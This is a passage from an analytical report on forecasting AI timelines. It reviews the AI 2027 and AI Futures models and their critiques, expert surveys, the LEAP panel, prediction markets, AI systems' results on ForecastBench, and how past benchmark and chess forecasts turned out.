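Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour 55% of the weight in research and compute 45%, shows how much this could matter. If both grew at the same rate in the past and only labour grows from now on, an r of 1.4 drops to 0.77, and progress slows. However, better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency lets researchers run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, r goes back to 1.4.

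The question is whether small experiments can replace large ones. As evidence that they can, Forethought cites OpenAI's success in predicting some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of its compute. The small experiments on transformers and LSTMs described earlier suggest otherwise. Most of the advantage of transformers appeared only at large scale, so researchers limited to small experiments might have missed it.

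Training time is another obstacle, because large runs can last for months however quickly AI researchers come up with ideas. Forethought expects this to delay the acceleration but not prevent it, because developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run.

### The AI 2027 model and its critic

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent (far better than the best people at almost all mental work) before the end of 2027. It came with a simulation to forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of a company's best programmers much faster and more cheaply.

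A computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the equations and code that summer. The simplest version of the model started from METR's time horizons. It gave a probability of about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total time for all later doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

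The horizon then becomes infinite, whatever its starting value. Titotal noted that this would happen before the end of 2029 even if AI started out able to do only tasks that take people a nanosecond. The 10% had a huge effect on the result, but the authors gave it no uncertainty range and little justification.

Because of the curve, the definition of the milestone also had little effect on the forecast date. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six weeks, and another thought ten years. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, those horizons would be reached more than two years apart. On the accelerating curve, with the feedback from AI research included, titotal found a gap of only about six months.

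Titotal also ran the feedback calculation backwards. It implied that AI had sped up progress by more than 50% since 2022, although one of the authors had estimated 3% to 30%. In the model's more complicated version, the write-up showed a curve fitted to an AI research benchmark, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had entered by hand. Titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's data on task lengths almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached infinity and the other reached a few months.

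Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the authors, replied that some of these points were mistakes or poor explanations on their part, promised corrections and paid titotal $500. They still thought that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that no better model existed. Lifland later added that the corrections might move their median significantly. One commenter asked what people should base decisions on instead. Titotal had already declined to offer another model and had recommended plans that would work under very different timelines.

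The reply is a reasonable defence of taking early dates seriously, but it doesn't answer the technical criticism. A forecaster can believe that AI may advance very quickly without believing that a particular curve shows when it will reach the milestone. Even if AI did reach it in 2027, that would not justify a calculation that gives nearly the same date whether the starting horizon is 15 minutes or a nanosecond.

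### The AI Futures Model

The team published a replacement in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides progress into three stages. The main milestones are:

- Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: AI also matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, so the company no longer needs human researchers.
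- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.
- Superintelligence: AI is further above the best people than they are above the typical professional, by a factor of two.

The forecaster first chooses the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need. The model converts that horizon into a level of effective compute, then simulates how quickly chips, staff and AI's own contribution to research will raise effective compute to that level. Once it is reached, progress depends mostly on how fast research taste improves and how quickly ideas get harder to find, the same opposing forces as in the feedback equation. With Lifland's median values and no help from extra chips or better coding, each doubling of the speed-up in research takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get quicker.

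With Lifland's values, the new model put full coding automation about five years later than the old one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI research assistants. The old model had left out diminishing returns by mistake, and a bug had exaggerated the early speed-up. Three other changes account for a year each: including the compute needed for experiments, assuming slower growth in compute and staff, and revising other estimates, mostly for the time horizon. The team said that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had.

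The time horizon remained the weakest part. Kokotajlo didn't know whether the milestone needed a horizon of one month or 100 years. He preferred a curve on which doublings get easier, because an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. When he switched to a plain exponential and changed nothing else, his date for an Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034.

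### Three revisions in 2026

The team moved its dates earlier in April, August and November. The table shows the medians for an Automated Coder, including each forecaster's personal adjustments to the model:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April revision | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April the main reason was faster progress in coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) switched to METR's revised tasks, added results from new models, and shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. If ten doublings remain at a constant pace, going from 5.5 months to 4 moves the forecast date 15 months earlier.

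Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one (at an 80% success rate), because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that moves the predicted date another six months earlier. METR's measurements can justify a shorter doubling time, but they contain no information about the horizon at which a company could do without its programmers.

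The August revision mainly added new evidence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) introduced two other anchors, revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers. The basic revenue method extends the trend in AI companies' sales until they make up most of the world economy. Sales were about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing 4.1-fold a year, a rate at which they would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The team had already acknowledged that revenue trends often change, and that it is unclear what level of revenue would show that AI had reached human ability.

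They preferred the coding speed-up, and explained it with a model simple enough to do by hand. It assumes that the speed-up minus one, which is the gain over working without AI, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median values were a speed-up of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder:

wait = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The next table changes one number at a time, using other figures that the team cites:

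| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current speed-up of 1.2, the top of METR's trial results | May 2029 |
| Current speed-up of 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from the same surveys after a correction | November 2027 |
| Speed-up of 32 for an Automated Coder, from the full model | September 2028 |

Choosing between the trial and the survey moves the date by 20 months. METR thought its trial understated the speed-up, and staff surveys probably overstate it. But this is an improvement on the time horizon, because researchers can narrow the range with better trials.

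The three anchors gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the thresholds. Instead, the same forecasters decided what horizon, speed-up and revenue would mark the milestone, and they already had a date in mind from earlier work.

The November revision followed METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which the team calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. All the forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

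Lifland and colleagues reached the new date in several ways. Extending recent progress in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported gave mid-2028. They also kept only the AI Futures Model runs in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027, but it was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Cotra wrote in November that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

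Filtering the runs is a sensible way to use new evidence if the equations are right. But even with Kokotajlo's values, the most aggressive of the team's, fewer than 4% of runs had reached 1.7. A result that surprising may mean the equations are wrong, in which case the few matching runs may be a poor guide to what comes next. The filter also relies on METR's guess about how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. If Tadepalli's lower estimate is right, the filter should keep different runs.

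### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, numbers a modeller has to set. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces them to eight. Its author, Thomas Kwa, spent about 15 hours on it and left out time horizons.

The model has two equations. The first is a version of the feedback equation:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

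S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that are left, so when f is one half, they get through them twice as fast. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β plays the part of b. The second equation gives f:

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises after that. The value of f approaches 1 but never reaches it, so Kwa forecasts the year when AI will be able to do 99% of the tasks, with a median of 2032.

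Kwa describes most of his parameter values as educated guesses. The date depends most on v and β. His range for v implies that going from 50% to 99% automation requires between about 1,000 and 240 million times more effective compute. At the growth rate he assumes for January 2026, 13-fold a year, that would take 2.7 to 7.5 years.

If we leave out the feedback and assume constant growth of 13-fold a year, automation reaches 99% in late 2031, using the middle of Kwa's ranges for v and for the starting level of automation. The full simulation gives almost the same date because, at these values, the acceleration from AI research roughly cancels out the diminishing returns and the slower growth in compute that Kwa assumes after 2029.

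Kwa's values also differ sharply from Forethought's. With compute fixed and AI doing all the research, the middle of his ranges gives an r of about 0.3, which is too low for software to accelerate by itself. Forethought's best guess was between 0.5 and 2. Kwa still gets early dates because he expects compute to keep growing.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. But the models he has in mind all assume that growth in effective compute will keep producing automation at a fairly regular rate, so their agreement isn't evidence for that assumption. Kwa also says he probably can't test his model on earlier years, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

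### Equations or parameters

Crox moved the biological anchors forecast by 13 years by correcting its inputs, without changing its equations. Changes to the equations mattered more in the December 2025 AI Futures Model. About three of the five years by which its forecast moved came from adding diminishing returns and experiments, and from changing how early AI assistance affects research.

The most influential parameter in the AI Futures Model sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. According to METR, changing it can move the date of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. It can't simply be refined like a measurement, because changing it replaces one type of curve with another, and titotal showed that the data fit different accelerating curves about equally well.

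Extra detail in the equations has changed the dates much less. Kwa removed 25 parameters and still got a date within the range of the larger model. But he could not remove the number that converts something measurable, such as effective compute, into the share of a job that AI can do. Every model here has such a number. Cotra based hers on the brain, Epoch AI on a poll of its staff, and Kokotajlo on his impression of Claude Opus 4.6. In models of this kind, the date depends largely on that number and the assumed growth rates, and researchers can measure only the growth rates in advance.

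This also makes the models hard to correct. When Halley's comet came back a month earlier than predicted, astronomers trusted the law of gravity and looked for influences they had left out. When Anthropic's progress surprised the AI Futures Project in November 2026, the team considered changing both the parameter values and the equations, but could not establish which had been wrong.

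## Surveys, expert panels and prediction markets

Cotra, Kokotajlo and Kwa each relied on their own judgement for numbers that nobody could measure. Other researchers use no model and instead ask people when a milestone will arrive. They may ask AI researchers, economists, traders who bet on the answer, or superforecasters, who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

### When to trust an expert's judgement

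Experts forecast best when problems are stable, recur often and can be split into parts, and above all when they soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain knows the result the next day, and can learn from hundreds of such forecasts a year.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, list ten conditions that favour good expert judgement, drawn from earlier research on expertise. They think forecasts of human-level AI clearly meet only one, that people expect some errors. Forecasters can't practise on earlier cases, and many will have retired before the date they predicted.

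Experts can improve their chances of forecasting correctly by breaking the problem into parts and making short-term predictions along the way. They can also turn their criteria into a formula, which often predicts better than the expert does. This favours models like Kwa's, even though many of his inputs are guesses.

Armstrong and Sotala add that people are fairly good at estimating how long a project will take, at least when it is someone else's, if it needs only time and money. They are not good at it if the project needs a new idea. Many early forecasters said that AI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second, but did not show that computing power would be enough.

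### The 2012 study and its spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala also examined past forecasts. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

The predicted dates for AI varied enormously, and experts often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala used the dates to test a popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The dates did not support it, since only 12 of 55 forecasters had named one within five years of their own expected death. There was more support for another joke, that AI is always about 20 years away. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 classed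 as non-expert (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nothing distinguished the experts from everyone else.

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, found that this comparison rested on a spreadsheet error. The public data had no column that recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column on how each prediction was made, which included the label "expert authority". That label covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An expert who used a model or an argument was counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

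Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's occupation:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups seem to differ, although each contains few predictions. But the table doesn't show which group is more accurate. People who think human-level AI is close are more likely to work on it, which would make that group optimistic whether or not its members know more. The correction also doesn't explain why forecasters disagree so widely, or give them the feedback they lack.

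### What 2,778 AI researchers expected

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The team asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, which they called full automation of labour. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

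The researchers' median date was 2047 for machines being able to do every task and 2116 for their being able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues did not know why. One possible reason is that people think of a job as more than its list of tasks, since somebody also has to decide what needs doing and take responsibility for it. The team also asked about particular occupations before the question on full automation, which may have reminded people of jobs that seem hard to automate. They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but only in the question about tasks. None of this seems enough to explain a 69-year gap. More likely, many respondents had no settled view of the date and worked one out from whatever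 the question brought to mind.

The form of the question also affected the forecasts. The team asked some respondents for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance by a given year. Answers to the second question implied later dates. For example, someone might say the chance would reach 50% by 2045, but answer 30% when asked for the chance by 2045. Grace and colleagues combined both kinds of answer, so 2047 is a compromise between two differing sets of forecasts.

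Wording can have much larger effects on very small probabilities. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they gave a percentage, and one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of events such as a lightning strike for comparison.

The date for every task had also moved 13 years earlier in one year, from 2060 in the same team's 2022 survey to 2047. We shouldn't treat 2047 as what AI researchers believe now, because a forecast that moves that much in a year will probably move again, and the 2023 respondents answered almost a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

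### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A one-off survey gives its respondents no feedback. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to provide some with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has questioned the same people repeatedly since June 2025 and is due to run until 2028. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy as the experts. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The panelists give numerical forecasts and explain their reasoning, and most questions have an answer that the institute can check later.

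Members of the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and when they didn't, they usually expected less progress. Forecasts differed little between the four groups of experts, and economists were no more sceptical than people in the AI industry. The institute made 408 comparisons between the groups and found a statistically significant difference in 32, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

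But individual experts disagreed widely. In 2025 the institute asked how likely it was that by 2040 AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less.

In spring 2026, for its eighth round of questions, the institute repeated a question from the first round for the first time. It had asked panelists to rate AI's effect on society by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average ratings, nine months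 apart:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Every group moved up, and the superforecasters moved most, closing about half of the gap between them and the experts. But the changes were small. About three quarters of the panelists stayed within one level of their earlier answer, and 11% moved down by more than one level. Over roughly the same period, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecast dates for an Automated Coder about 1.5 to 2 years earlier.

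The institute also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. These dates are easy to misread because they leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying by 0.8 to account for that chance lowers the probabilities to 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057 rather than 2050.

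The same panelists expected much faster progress on METR's time horizon. The median expert thought that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Their median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 and 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

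The experts' two dates put AGI about 20 years after an eight-hour horizon. If the horizon kept doubling every 4.3 months, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in less than three years. So the typical expert must either expect the trend to slow sharply or think that AGI requires a great deal that METR's tasks don't measure. Kokotajlo, who thought a one-year horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder, disagrees with the panel mainly about how to interpret the trend.

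### A share of votes is not a probability

The institute at first misreported what one of the panel's best-known results meant. In 2025 the panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute announced that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%.

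But the question asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality, not how likely each scenario was. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including titotal, pointed out that nobody can get a probability from such an answer, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning.

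Suppose one expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens, and 10% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. The average share she expects is

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%

Another expert thinks rapid progress has a 40% chance but reports the most likely result of the vote, which he thinks is 10%. His answer is lower than hers, even though he thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as she does.

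Even the slow-progress scenario included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Panelists who expected less still had to choose this scenario as the closest match, so their vote for it doesn't mean they expected everything in it.

The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Asking about votes makes sense because no benchmark can settle which of three long descriptions fits the world best, and a vote at least produces a definite result. But it also makes the forecast partly about the other panelists' opinions.

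### Prediction platforms

Prediction platforms publish their forecasts and update them continuously. On a market such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 30 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 40% chance expects to gain 10 cents by buying it. Such purchases push the price up until few traders think the contract is underpriced, so people read the price as a probability. On Metaculus, forecasters enter their probabilities directly and compete for a good score, and the site combines their answers.

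The combined forecasts are usually well calibrated, so events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. A study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences checked about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the forecasts generally matched what happened but had systematic errors in some of the most important areas.

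Markets are less suited to distant milestones. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive in 2050, and a trader in 2026 can buy a contract that will then pay $1. If savings earn 5% a year, 31 cents put in a bank in 2026 would also grow to $1 by 2050. The trader therefore has no reason to pay more than 31 cents for the contract, and anyone who reads that price as a probability would give a certain event a 31% chance. A market can avoid this by paying interest on traders' stakes, but traders would still wait decades to find out whether they were right.

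Every platform also needs criteria for resolving its questions, and people betting money have a reason to look for loopholes in them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that people constantly game the criteria on prediction markets, and that the markets cover only a small range of questions. A reasonable person could dispute almost every word of a definition of general AI.

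### Two definitions of general AI

The survey of AI authors and the expert panel both asked about something that people might call general AI, but they defined it differently:

| | Grace and colleagues | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Quality | Better than human workers | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile in 2025 |
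| Cost | Less than a human worker | Up to five times as much as a human worker |
| Who decides | Nobody | A majority of the panel |
| Median date | 2047 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| When people answered | October 2023 | April and May 2026 |

LEAP's definition looks easier to meet overall because it excludes physical work and lets the AI miss a tenth of the tasks in each job. Its quality standard may be higher, but that standard applies only to the tasks the definition covers.

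The difference in cost matters less than it appears. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an AI that costs five times as much as a person would cost the same as the person in about eight months.

The word "every" matters far more, because it makes the date depend on the last occupation AI masters. Suppose AI reaches the required standard in one occupation after another, at an even pace, between 2030 and 2050. Under these same assumptions, a question about half of all occupations would resolve in 2040, and a question about every occupation in 2050.

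LEAP's milestone should come sooner, but the panel gave it a later date, so the definitions can't explain the difference between the two medians. LEAP's criteria also require most of the panel to agree that AGI exists, which could take some time. But the two groups contain different people, and as we have seen, AI researchers' own answers depended heavily on the wording.

In other comparisons, the forecasters disagree about how AI will progress. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. LEAP defines AGI in a similar way, but its median expert gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. METR's assessment of Anthropic was published between the two forecasts and probably explains some of the gap, but a more careful definition would not remove the rest.

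### Scoring and combining forecasts

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to something that doesn't happen hasn't necessarily made a mistake. To judge forecasters fairly, researchers score many forecasts together, often with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

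A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she thinks an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, where lower is better. If she says 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same as if she had said 50%.

The Brier score also shows why combining forecasts helps. Suppose three people give an event chances of 40%, 60% and 90%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.01, an average of about 0.18. Averaging their forecasts gives a combined forecast of 63%, which scores 0.13. If the event doesn't happen, their average score is 0.44 and the combined forecast scores 0.40. The combined forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, though the best individual may beat it.

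Averaging forecasts works because people's errors partly cancel, but it doesn't remove an error they all share. If everyone on a panel underestimates how fast AI is improving, the panel's average will too, and adding more people who think the same way won't correct it.

### AI systems as forecasters

Some AI systems can now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. The main comparison between AI systems and superforecasters is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions come from prediction platforms and from regularly updated data such as share prices.

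In October 2025 superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best language model. *How well can large language models predict the future*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports Brier scores of 0.101 for that model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. A forecaster would get roughly these scores by always giving the correct outcome a probability of 68% or 72%, respectively.

Early in 2026 the LEAP panel predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Many of the superforecasters added that beating their score would mean little, because many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sport and financial data. One pointed out that if enough AI systems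 take the test, one will eventually beat the score by luck.

By July several systems had matched the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, searches for recent information, has several models make forecasts, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally accurate, and the institute describes the result as parity, not a win for AI.

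Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes even that. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. The superforecasters answered different questions in 2024 from those given to current AI, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare their scores. They also worked largely alone, although they normally work in teams, which do better, and they rarely updated their forecasts. The institute itself warns that the adjustment grows less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

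Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. On questions from prediction platforms, the systems could see the current public price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts matched those prices almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.994. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared the entrants' forecasts on these questions with the prices they had seen. Among entrants with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it once he allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, so copying can't explain why Cassi's system was ahead of nearly every other entrant.

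Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by having its best forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The professionals' lead was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. But four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI system, and a team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by 12 points. In the separate Metaculus Cup, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the competing companies.

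On questions that resolve within months, a good AI system now does about as well as a team of skilled people and is much cheaper. This could help people who forecast AI progress, since one system could answer thousands of small questions about chips, spending and benchmark scores and revise its answers every day. Alexander notes that it could also explore what would happen under different conditions, such as if a new law passed. But AI systems in 2025 did significantly worse on conditional questions, and the experts he spoke to thought current ones were still behind the best people.

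Nobody has shown that AI systems are equally good at forecasting AI. Alexander reports that both superforecasters and AI systems have underestimated AI progress every year. One of his examples is a summer 2026 forecast of only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Some of the experts he consulted don't think these misses show a problem specific to AI forecasting. An AI system can learn from thousands of resolved questions about elections and interest rates, but like Armstrong and Sotala's experts in 2012, it has no examples of general AI arriving.

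## How past forecasts of AI turned out

General AI has not arrived, so nobody knows yet who predicted its date correctly. But many narrower forecasts can now be checked, including those of benchmark scores, company revenues and solutions to famous mathematical problems.

### Computer chess

David Levy's 1989 poll of computer chess specialists, on when a program would beat the world champion, came due in 1997. Muehlhauser's essay for MIRI gives the spread of the 43 answers:

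| Answer | Participants |
|---|---|
| 1992 to 1995 | 13 |
| 1997 (correct) | 1 |
| 1998 to 2009 | 17 |
| 2010 to 2056 | 11 |
| Never | 1 |

The median answer was somewhere between 1998 and 2009. Few people knew more about chess programs than the respondents, yet two thirds of the respondents expected the milestone too late. Ray Kurzweil's extrapolation did far better. Muehlhauser adds that the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected pundits' predictions about politics, also found simple extrapolation hard to beat.

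Chess suited extrapolation unusually well, though, and we remember Kurzweil's forecast partly because it came true. To know how often extrapolation works, we would need a list of all the trends people extended at the time, including those that did not continue.

### The MATH benchmark

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy, and each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results:

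| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters gave probability distributions, and the results for MATH and MMLU fell far in the tails of those distributions. They did not expect models to pass 50% on MATH until 2025. Steinhardt thought even that was too optimistic, because the best model in 2021 scored 6.9%.

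Google's Minerva model accounted for almost the entire rise on MATH. Google published it on 30 June 2022, the date the forecasts were for. If Google had published it a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

Hypermind's software limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, which explains some but not most of the error. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast without the limit, and the group gave only about a one-in-four chance that models would score above 50.3% on MATH by 2026.

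A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how scores on earlier benchmarks had changed soon after their release. The best score on one of them, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who knew this would still not have predicted Minerva, but might have given a large jump more than a negligible chance.

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score fell at the 66th. He had also correctly identified most of the sources of improvement, though he forgot that larger models usually train on more data. Metaculus forecasters did about as well.

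Hypermind's forecasters did badly on MMLU again. In July 2022, their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two published methods would already have given 74.2%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. One contestant did not forecast MMLU because he had known GPT-4's score for months before it was public.

The 2023 result for MATH also depended on the resolution criteria. Weeks after the deadline, a paper reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% when it could run code. The contest excluded calculators, so such a score would not have counted, but a reader pointed out that the Metaculus question did not seem to rule it out. A forecaster who was right about the technology could still have missed by 15 points because of the calculator ban.

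### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They made forecasts and tried to persuade one another until October, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, the deadlines for 38 of the 172 questions had passed.

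The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
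| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. Minerva again explains part of the difference. In the opening round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that models would score above 55% on MATH in 2024, because they had not accounted for Minerva's result. Steinhardt notes that some experts may simply have heard of it in time.

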